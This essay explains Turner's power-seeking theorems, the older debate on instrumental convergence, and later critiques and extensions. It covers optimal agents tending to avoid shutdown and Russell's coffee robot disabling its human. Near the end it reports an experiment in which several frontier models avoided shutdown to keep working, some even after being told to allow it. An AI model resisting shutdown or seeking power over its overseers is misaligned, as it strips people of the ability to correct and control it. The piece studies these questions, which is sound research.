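# Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems and their early use in arguments for existential risk from AI

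## What were the power-seeking theorems meant to settle, and how do they define power?

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what most goals would lead an agent to do. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, and several co-authors published them in two papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021 and 2022. The first paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021), proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Writers on existential risk from AI, above all the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, soon cited the results as formal support for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power. Turner later lost faith in the first result's usefulness. In 2023 he added a note to his plain-language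 account of it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

### The dispute over instrumental convergence

The theorems formalise an older idea. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example, in a talk he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess-playing robot. A robot that values only chess has a reason to stop people turning it off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't play chess once it is off. It also has a reason to gather space, time, energy and matter, because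 more of these help with almost any goal. Omohundro recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew followed this logic easily, while people in his lecture audiences stood up red-faced to object to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, preserving one's current goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He noted that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but we would not normally call that a drive. He also qualified the thesis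 by saying that an agent that cannot easily gather resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to accumulate more.

Other researchers thought that this line of argument attributed human nature to machines. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made the case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an opinion piece for Scientific American. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, they wrote, and among primates intelligence was a route to social dominance, so people conflate the two. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and have no such instinct, and that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". This does not answer Omohundro or Bostrom, since neither had relied on an instinct. Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against attributing human motives to machines.

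The better exchange took place in the public comments under LeCun's announcement of the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a toy environment in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches the human off. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no emotions or instincts.

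LeCun answered that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and that they could add new terms when bad behaviour appeared. Zador doubted that killing people would often be the best plan even for a machine with a badly chosen goal, because people retaliate and a sufficiently powerful robot would have many other ways to protect itself. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing people is optimal are "probably close to a set of measure 0", a vanishingly small share of all scenarios. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, summing up the thread, thought the central disagreement was whether people can handle the gap between the objective they give a machine and what they want.

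Russell's example is valid and shows that self-protection can be optimal without an instinct, but it covers only one reward in one environment. Zador was asking how often this happens across goals and situations, and neither man had a way of counting. The theorems were meant to answer that question. LeCun's point about safeguards raises the separate question of which objectives people will write down, and no theorem about goals in general could answer it.

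*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had already treated instrumental convergence formally. It models a universe divided into regions, each in some state, and an agent with a pool of resources. The resources the agent allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions, and the agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. The central theorem concerns such a region. If the agent can extract resources from it without a lasting loss, and those resources would allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, then every optimal strategy includes some resource-producing action in that region. The agent's indifference therefore does not protect people who live there. A further theorem extends the result to an agent that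 cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that the mathematics was not difficult and that readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious would find the theorems trivial. Much of the conclusion follows from how they set up the model, in which resources can only widen the agent's choices. Turner objected that the earlier paper assumed that utility functions depend on "resources", and asked what resources are and why an AI's goals must depend on them. His description is a little loose, because utility in that model attaches to the states of regions and resources matter only for the actions they unlock. The objection still has force, because a sceptic who doubts that a wide range of goals favours gathering resources will not be persuaded by a model with a built-in category of things that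 are useful for acting. Turner wanted to start with only an environment and arbitrary rewards, and to derive the usefulness of power from the structure of the environment.

### A small environment

The environments are Markov decision processes, or MDPs, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions an agent can take in them, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action.

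In an MDP with five states, the agent begins in *start*. It can shut down, which takes it to *off*, or continue, which takes it to a *junction*. From the junction it can go to *A* or *B*. *Off*, *A* and *B* are terminal states, meaning the agent can never leave them. Turner's post describes a game with the same structure, in which a player either eats candy at once or waits and then chooses between chocolate and hugging a friend.

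A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to every state. The agent collects that reward at each time step it spends in the state, so an agent that reaches a terminal state keeps collecting its reward forever. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The discount rate, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much future reward counts. At γ = 1/2, reward one step ahead counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps ahead counts a quarter as much. An optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward, and a state's optimal value is the total discounted reward the agent collects by following an optimal policy from that state.

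Suppose the reward per step is 0.6 in *off*, 0.1 at the junction, 0.9 in *A* and 0.2 in *B*. An agent with γ near 0 considers little beyond the next reward, so it prefers 0.6 to 0.1 and shuts down. With γ near 1, one low reward at the junction matters little compared with 0.9 at every later step, so the optimal policy is to continue to *A*. The optimal policy changes at γ = 0.625. If the reward in *A* were only 0.5, shutting down would be optimal at every discount rate. Some goals therefore favour shutdown, and an argument for instrumental convergence has to be about how many do not.

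### POWER

Turner and colleagues took their notion of power from what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A reward function can stand for a goal, and the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there could do at it. Averaging that value over many reward functions measures how well placed an agent is before anyone has said what its goal will be. The measure, after two corrections, is what they call POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

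POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V(s, γ) is its optimal value under the reward function R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen probability distribution.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front converts the discounted sum of an endless stream of rewards, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, into a weighted average per time step. At γ = 0.99, a state from which the agent receives a reward of 0.6 at every step forever has a value of 60. Subtracting the present reward of 0.6 leaves 59.4, and multiplying by 0.01/0.99 gives 0.6 again. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. The formula is undefined at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but POWER approaches a limit at both ends, and Turner and colleagues use those limits.

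For the five-state environment, let each state's reward be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in *off* has no choices left and receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so *off* has POWER 1/2. From the junction, the agent can go to whichever of *A* and *B* has the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. From *start*, with γ near 1, it can reach the best of three terminal states, and the largest of three draws averages 3/4.

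The highest of n draws averages n/(n + 1), because n random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average, and the highest point sits one gap below the top. A second lasting end state raises POWER by 1/6 and a third by only 1/12, so each extra option adds less than the one before. Even a state with a thousand reachable end states has less than twice the POWER of *off*.

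The discount rate matters at *start*, where the agent has to pass through the junction to reach *A* or *B*. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next step, so it effectively has two options, *off* and the junction, and its POWER is close to 2/3. In general, POWER at *start* is 2/3 + γ²/12, which rises to 3/4 as γ approaches 1 and the agent gives more weight to the later choice between *A* and *B*.

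These figures all depend on the uniform distribution. Under a distribution that always gives *off* a reward of 1 and every other state 0, *off* has POWER 1 and the junction has POWER 0. This dependence is awkward for a theory meant to hold without knowing the agent's goal, so the 2021 paper compares each distribution with the versions of it produced by permuting which state gets which reward.

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another when the state it leads to has at least as much POWER, averaged over the possible next states if chance plays a part. At *start*, continuing seeks more POWER than shutting down, because the junction has POWER 2/3 and *off* has 1/2. Yet with γ near 1, the agent had 3/4 before it moved, so even the power-seeking action leaves it with less. At the junction it must then move to *A* or *B*, which each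 have POWER 1/2. Agents in this theory generally give up options to get what they want, much as people earn money in order to spend it. Turner's example is a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. Turner wrote that the question of whether the clown gained power is ill-posed, because the theft sought POWER and the burning threw it away.

The definition also explains resources in terms of power, reversing the usual order. On Turner's account, a resource is whatever raises an agent's POWER from its present position, so nobody has to list the resources in advance. Money, for example, gives its owner power because of the owner's situation, and would be of little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

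An older measure, empowerment, counts roughly how many different observations an agent's actions can bring about a fixed number of steps ahead. Turner and colleagues rejected it because the number of steps is arbitrary and because it can give two states the same score when one clearly allows more control over what happens along the way. They acknowledged that POWER can also give odd results, because it assumes the agent acts optimally. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so a person holding a pen at the lottery counter counts as very powerful. An appendix to the paper offers a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the optimal one.

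This definition of power doesn't refer to other people. An MDP has a single decision-maker, and anyone else appears only through the states and the probabilities of moving between them, like the human in Russell's example who might reach for the off switch. The researcher John Wentworth, reviewing *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, praised its notion of power but pointed out that an MDP treats the whole world as one undivided state, which makes it hard to talk about resources or about several agents competing for them, and Turner agreed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's earlier model could at least describe an agent stripping a particular region of resources. A state with high POWER is one from which an agent could do well at many goals, which might be because the agent dominates everyone around it or because it has a full battery and an open door. Turner and colleagues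 wrote in 2021 that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

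## What did the 2021 paper prove about optimal policies?

POWER depends on which reward functions one averages over, and so does any claim about what is optimal for most goals. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most of them" has no definite meaning without a way to count them. Turner and colleagues sorted reward functions into families, called orbits, and counted within each one. An orbit consists of one reward function and all the others produced by permuting its rewards among the states.

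### Orbits and what "most" means

Suppose the agent in the five-state environment cares only about its average reward per step in the long run (the case γ = 1), so that only its end state matters: *off* if it shuts down, *A* or *B* if it continues. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three end states:

| Reward in *off* | Reward in *A* | Reward in *B* | Best choice at *start* |
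|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | continue, to *A* |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | continue, to *B* |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | continue, to *A* |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | continue, to *B* |

Shutting down is best in two cases and continuing in four. Only the order of the rewards matters, so any three different numbers give the same split. A full orbit also permutes the rewards at *start* and the junction. Five different rewards give 120 versions, and *off* has the highest reward of the three end states in 40 of them, again a third.

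The proof works by swapping states. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of *off* and *A* moves the highest end-state reward to *A*, which makes continuing best. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, because swapping back recovers the original, so at least as many versions favour continuing as favour shutdown. The same swap doesn't always turn a version that favours continuing into one that favours shutdown. If *B* has the highest reward, swapping *off* and *A* leaves it there, and continuing is still best. Swapping *off* with *B* also turns each version that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing, which is why the count here is four to two.

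In the paper, "most reward functions favour continuing over shutting down" means that in every orbit, at least as many versions make continuing strictly better as make shutting down strictly better. This is a rather weak sense of "most", since ties don't count and an even split is enough, but it has to hold even in the orbits of very unusual goals. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to *off* and 0 to every other state has five versions, one for each state that could get the 1. One version favours shutdown and two favour continuing. The other two put the 1 at *start* or the junction, where the agent can't stay, so they favour neither option.

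The definition also covers uncertainty about the goal. One can permute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function. One then counts how many of the permuted distributions make continuing more likely to be optimal than shutting down, and how many make it less likely.

Turner's 2019 preprint of the paper made a stronger assumption, that the reward in each state was an independent draw from the same distribution. This gives exact odds. If a far-sighted agent can settle in any one of eleven states, each has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best. But a sceptic can ask why rewards should look like that, and Turner wrote in the preprint that he could prove little of interest without the assumption, because a suitably tailored distribution could favour any part of the environment. Orbits deal with this problem by counting the tailored distribution alongside the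 versions that favour other parts. The preprint's assumption is then a special case in which the orbit has only one member, because permuting independent, identically distributed rewards changes nothing. The more general result gives "at least half" instead of exact odds.

### Keeping options open at any discount rate

Suppose an agent at *start* can enter a left corridor, which leads only to *C*, or a right corridor, which leads to *A* or *B*. If we swap the two corridors, and swap *C* with *A*, the agent's only path on the left matches, step for step, one of its two paths on the right.

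Proposition 6.6 concerns states that match in this way. A course of action counts as worth taking if some reward function makes it uniquely best. If every course worth taking from one state matches, after some swaps, a course available from a second state, then the second state has at least as much POWER as the first under most distributions. The right corridor therefore tends to have more POWER than the left at any discount rate.

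Proposition 6.9 is about actions, and it requires the same kind of match between what the agent can do after one action and what it can do after another. The regions these two actions lead to must also be separate from the rest of the environment, so that the agent can't enter them by a third action. The action that leads to the larger set of options then tends to seek more POWER and tends to be optimal, again at every discount rate. For most reward functions, entering the right corridor is at least as good as entering the left.

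Turner and colleagues also suggested applying their results to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase permanently removes options, so optimal policies should tend to avoid breaking it. This claim is only about the immediate choice. A robot that leaves the vase intact can still break it later, and many reward functions will favour doing so.

The match has to include timing, because discounting makes a reward's value depend on when the agent receives it. This makes the symmetry hard to satisfy, and even the five-state environment lacks it. The agent can be in *off* after one step but needs two to reach *A* or *B*, so no swap turns one course into the other.

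The tendency can reverse there. For example, the rewards 10, 9, 6, 0 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 60 different ways. When γ = 1/2, continuing is worth the average of the junction's reward and the higher of the rewards in *A* and *B*, while shutting down is worth the reward in *off*. Shutting down is better in 32 of the 60 arrangements. An average of two rewards rarely beats a single high one, so an impatient agent often does better by taking the high reward immediately.

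### Where an agent ends up when it doesn't discount

Theorem 6.13 drops the requirement about timing by considering only average-optimal policies, which maximize average reward per step in the long run. What happens on the way to a lasting outcome doesn't affect that average. The theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns, where a pattern gives the share of time the agent spends in each state. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one after some states are swapped, and no state in either set may appear in the agent's other long-run patterns worth choosing. Under these conditions, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up in the larger set. The five-state environment qualifies because *A* alone is a copy of *off* and the agent also has *B*.

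Under Corollary 6.14, the version that matters for shutdown, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given state where the agent could stay forever, as long as the agent can reach at least one other such state with certainty.

Optimal policies may still pass through a state that they tend not to end up in. For example, the corollary implies that a robot that could stand still in the middle of a room will tend not to stay on that spot forever, though it may well cross it. Shutdown is different if the model represents it as a terminal state. An agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so a tendency not to end up in *off* is a tendency never to enter it.

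Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules but drop the score, so that a reward function can assign any number to any screen. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops forever on a "game over" screen that shows the final position. If moving left runs into a ghost, it leads to only one final screen, whereas moving right keeps the game going and leaves other final screens within reach. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions in the count look nothing like the real score. Under many of these reward functions, staying alive for now is optimal only because the player can then die on a screen with a higher reward.

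The example also depends on how predictable the ghosts are. If a ghost moves at random, the player may be unable to guarantee any particular final screen other than the one to the left, in which case the corollary no longer applies. The same problem arises in the five-state environment if a coin toss decides whether continuing leads to *A* or *B*. With rewards of 10, 6 and 0, shutting down is now best in four of the six arrangements, because a guaranteed 6 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0. With rewards of 10, 4 and 0, continuing is best in four. Neither choice is best for most arrangements in every orbit, because the agent can no longer pick the better of *A* and *B*.

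### More POWER but less often optimal

The paper's results are not trivially true by definition, because optimal policies can tend to favor a state with less POWER. Appendix B gives an example in which rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is far-sighted, with γ just below 1. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

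A one-way street with three parking places gives the same POWER values as *start* and the junction. Going north takes a driver to the first place, from which they can still go on to the second and then the third. Going north-east takes them straight to the second. The first place has three lasting options, so its POWER is 3/4, and the second has two, so its POWER is 2/3. But only a driver who likes the first place best has a reason to go there, because anyone else would waste a step they could have spent somewhere better.

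The results about optimal actions don't cover this street, because the driver can reach the second and third places by either route, so the two sets of options overlap. Shutdown avoids this problem because an agent that is off can't go on to anything else. The theory therefore applies most cleanly to shutdown, but that depends on modelling shutdown as a dead end.

### Which permutations matter?

Turner and colleagues stated several limits. The theorems assume a finite environment whose full state the agent can observe, and an exactly optimal policy. Many real tasks are only partly observable, and the policies that AI systems learn are rarely optimal. The team wrote that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Turner had been much bolder in the 2019 preprint, where he concluded that the far-sighted optimal policies of most reinforcement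 learning agents acting in the real world are "malign".

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related criticism that theorems of this kind rest on substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces. That seems right, because a lower discount rate, a coin toss or an overlapping route can remove the guarantee.

The count gives equal weight to every permutation of a reward function, but designers choose reward functions on purpose. Turner and colleagues worried that the versions without bad incentives may be hard to specify. That could be true, but it is a claim about designers and does not follow from the count.

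The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised this gap most forcefully, in the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In one objection, he accepts the theorems but replaces the environment's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and Proposition 6.9 then implies that most reward functions favour going in.

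A smaller version shows the reversal. If *off* is split into four separate end states that the agent can choose between, and *A* and *B* stay the same, there are six end states. When all six have different rewards, a shutdown state has the highest reward in two thirds (4/6) of the arrangements, up from one third before the split.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. In that case, counting states doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on counting states.

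A defender has some good replies to the first half of this. An agent that is off cannot choose between four ways of being off. An agent in Dreamland is still running, so Thorstad has described confinement, not shutdown. The number of alternatives also matters, because four shutdown states outnumber two alternatives but not a million. And an agent outside Dreamland could usually run the same sheep-counting program, so a realistic environment would probably contain a copy of Dreamland outside Dreamland, in which case the count would still favour staying out.

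The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. Shutdown went from 2/6 to 4/6 only because the permutations could give four nearly identical states very different rewards. If the four must share one reward, shutdown is best in a third of cases again. Real goals often give many states the same reward. A reward function that depends only on how many people are healthy does this for a vast number of states, and permuting the states one by one turns it into functions that nobody could express in terms of health. The result therefore depends on which differences between states the modeller allows to affect the reward, a decision the theorems take as given.

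Thorstad's other objection applies even when everyone agrees on the environment. An agent acts on its own reward function, not on permuted versions of it, so facts about those versions don't by themselves show how it will behave. He suggests that the natural link between those facts and the agent's behaviour is luck, meaning that an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have ended up with one of the permuted reward functions. If so, people who train many similar agents should expect many of them to resist shutdown.

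He tests this on his own values, which put helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that he has the values he does. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping ranks highest in only 6 of the 24 permutations, but that doesn't raise his chance of turning to crime to three quarters.

One reply is that the theorems were never a forecast. Turner wrote in the preprint that because random goals lead to harmful behaviour, designers should have a specific reason to believe that the goal they chose will not. He was not worried that people would build agents with random goals. In his 2019 post he argued by analogy that if you learned that typing random strings usually makes your computer explode, you would not type your thesis just because it isn't random. This is a fair point about the burden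 of proof, and it counts against anyone who assumes that an agent will be harmless unless somebody gives it a desire for power. But designers need only give a reason, and Thorstad thinks training provides one, because it steers an agent towards some values and away from others.

A defender might also appeal to simplicity, though this gives only a weak guarantee. A program that computes a shutdown-favouring reward function and then swaps some states is not much longer than the original program, so a training process that prefers simple goals would still give the swapped, power-seeking version some probability. But if each extra bit of program length halves a goal's probability, and the swap takes 100 bits to describe, the argument guarantees the power-seeking version only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's probability. The true figure could be much higher, since many different swaps would produce a power-seeking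 goal, but this argument doesn't establish that.

Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. His argument has a gap, because an agent could learn that people regard shutdown as better without caring about it. Thorstad acknowledges that it is hard to assess how easily an agent could have ended up with permuted values in Turner and colleagues' model, because the model includes no training or value learning.

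## What did the 2022 paper prove once optimality was dropped?

The 2021 theorems describe agents that follow exactly optimal policies, which training rarely produces. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) asked how much of the argument holds without that assumption. They found that the swapping argument needs a retargetable decision procedure, not an optimal one. A procedure is retargetable if permuting its parameters moves its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

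### Retargetable decision procedures

The paper's running example is a Pac-Man game with three possible endings. A nearby ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. A decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a list of how much each ending is worth, and returns the probability of each ending. In the simplest version of the definition, a procedure is retargetable from death to survival if a single permutation turns every parameter setting that makes death more likely than survival into one that makes survival more likely than death.

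Picking the most valuable ending passes this test, by the same swap and with the same four-to-two count as in the five-state environment.

Picking an ending at random also meets the condition. It leads to survival with probability 2/3 whatever the parameter setting. No setting makes death more likely than survival, so there are no cases that the permutation must reverse.

Another procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its setting. Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives if it is any of the other five. Swapping 1 with any of those five turns the fatal setting into a safe one.

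A stubborn procedure that always chooses death fails the test, because no change to its parameter has any effect.

The name "retargetable" is therefore a little misleading. Nobody can steer the random procedure, and a procedure that always chose survival would qualify too.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that many other procedures have the same tendency, including one that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them. Their general result covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the larger set of options contains copies of the smaller one. For example, suppose Pac-Man can reach three endings and survives in two of them. Even if he always picks the worst ending, he tends to survive, because the worst ending is more often one of those two.

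The tendency can be weak. Suppose Pac-Man has three possible endings, one of which is death, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. As a satisficer, he accepts any ending that is good enough, so he picks at random among those worth at least 3. In the two arrangements where death is worth 0, he always survives. In the other four, death and one surviving ending are both good enough, and he dies half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two arrangements and less likely in none. Yet averaged over all six, he dies a third of the time, as often as if he had chosen at random among all three endings.

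### Theorem 3.6

In the 2021 paper, an even split was enough for "most". Turner and colleagues had conjectured that a larger advantage in options would produce a larger majority, and Theorem 3.6 confirms this for retargetable procedures. It compares a smaller set of outcomes with a larger one, and requires n permutations of the parameter that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set.
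2. The permuted settings all belong to the range of settings under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

The conclusion is that in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

The proof works by counting settings. Suppose k settings in an orbit favour the smaller set. As in the 2021 proof, the first permutation turns them into k different settings that favour the larger set. Each of the other n − 1 permutations gives another k, and the third condition ensures that none of these overlap, so at least nk settings favour the larger set. With one way to die and two ways to survive, death can be swapped with the cherry or with the apple, so n = 2 and the settings that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least two to one. The procedure that takes a number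 from 1 to 6 has five suitable swaps, which gives a ratio of five to one.

The result fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli give an example whose settings are the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. The procedure chooses death for 132, 213 and 321, and survival for the other three. Swapping the first two digits turns every fatal ordering into a safe one, and so does swapping the first and last. But both swaps produce the same three safe orderings, so there are only as many safe orderings as fatal ones, rather than twice as many.

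The second condition bears on Thorstad's Dreamland objection, which relied on giving very similar states very different rewards. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms of the 2021 paper to carry over to the theorems built on it. But the 2022 theorem can accommodate the view that four kinds of shutdown must share one reward. A modeller who holds this view can exclude all other reward functions from the range, so that a swap giving one of the four a different reward breaks the condition.

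Appendix D of the 2022 paper applies the same counting argument to the average-optimal policies studied in the 2021 paper. If an agent can stay forever in any of four states, then avoiding any given one of them is optimal for at least three quarters of the reward functions in each orbit. Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but they did not calculate that figure.

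Theorem 3.6 only compares two sets of outcomes and does not use POWER. Turner and Tadepalli call choosing the larger set power-seeking because a living Pac-Man has more options than a dead one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* studies finite decision trees in which an agent can assign any utilities to the final outcomes. It argues, however, that in many situations no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks the agent's options. In those situations, knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict what they will do.

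### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main application of their results is to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning systems because rewards are rare. The player starts in a room and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

For the first move, Turner and Tadepalli compare going down with the other four actions. If an agent simply takes the action with the highest reward, the reward functions that lead it to choose one of the other four outnumber those that lead it to go down by at least four to one. They prove the same ratio for an agent that learns by trial and error over 100 rounds, exploring at random with probability ε and otherwise repeating whatever looks best, before settling on the best action it has found. The main text gives only a heuristic argument for this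 learner, but Appendix C gives a proof. It relies on the learner finding the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which Turner and Tadepalli treat as close to 1. That is reasonable if the agent explores enough, since the bound is 0.92 at ε = 0.1, but it falls to 0.22 at ε = 0.01.

This result does not depend on whether the agent survives. Suppose going down is the only way to stay alive. If the parameter assigns rewards to actions, most settings still lead to one of the other four actions, and the agent dies. If the parameter instead assigns rewards to final outcomes and the agent plans accordingly, most settings favour going down. Turner and Tadepalli use this case to separate the two kinds of retargetability, and consider retargetability over actions less worrying. To apply the theorem to a real system, one therefore has to know what the system's parameters reward.

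Turner and Tadepalli next consider reward functions over outcomes, which can assign any number to any screen. They suppose that the agent maximizes the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000. Some screens are possible only if the agent has left the first room. Let n be the number of these divided by the number of other reachable screens, rounded down. They prove in Appendix C that at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving the room as favour staying. They did not count the screens but argue, plausibly, that n is large because leaving gives access to more rooms, scores and combinations of items. Most of these reward functions would look like random noise to a person.

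"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" also considers rewards that someone might write in practice, with a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch or amulet the agent holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. For perfect maximizers with positive rewards for every item, the paper proves a ratio of at least three to one in favour of leaving.

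"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" gives only an informal argument for a learning algorithm that can explore three more rooms, which contain a sword. The argument is that if the agent stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. But the agent could also finish with both items, which is always worth more than the key alone. A perfect maximizer would therefore leave with or without the swap, so the swap matters only for a learner that settles for less than the maximum.

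DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, is not retargetable here. Other researchers had reported that it scored zero in the game, from which Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the key. Changing the value of the items can't affect an agent that never collects one. This result also depends on the type of reward, since points for moving towards the key would have given DQN something to learn from. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has found, is probably retargetable because it can discover many combinations of items. Turner and Tadepalli trained no agents for the paper, so they did not test this.

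### Does capability bring retargetability?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate, based on the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore, that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. A training method is useful because people can change the reward and get an agent that does something else. If the method is good enough, they argue, changing the reward can also move an agent from goals that don't require power to goals that do. They conclude that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world. In 2022 they thought agents were not yet dangerous in this way because the agents couldn't learn the complex behaviour needed to keep running against their designers' wishes.

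That last point is now out of date. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

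None of this follows from Theorem 3.6, which assumes a procedure that is already retargetable from one set of outcomes to another. A procedure can be flexible about tasks without being retargetable away from shutdown. A company could train an assistant to do any of a thousand jobs and to stop whenever someone tells it to. If the training worked, giving the assistant a different job would never make it resist shutdown. Like the procedure that always chooses death, it would not be retargetable away from shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't apply to decision-making that isn't retargetable. Whether developers can reliably train such an assistant is an empirical question.

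The 2022 theorem covers more decision rules than the 2021 one. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that "tends to" still refers to orbits of objectives, not to any fixed agent.

### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), two researchers at DeepMind, tried to narrow this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals. They count only the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and call these the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

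Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that training is equally likely to produce any training-compatible goal. The agent then enters a state it never saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more new states, from which it can't return to any state from training. The rewards of these new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so permuting them always gives another training-compatible goal, which satisfies the second condition of Theorem 3.6.

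The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward of a recurrent state, one to which the agent can keep returning. Shutdown gives its reward only once here, whereas in the 2021 model an agent keeps receiving the reward of a terminal state. Suppose the agent can reach a recurrent state in two steps and stay there. At γ = 3/4, its discounted visits to that state add up to 3. If the reward is 10 for shutdown and 3 for each visit, shutting down is worth 10 and staying on is worth 9. After the swap, shutting down is worth 3 and staying on is worth 30.

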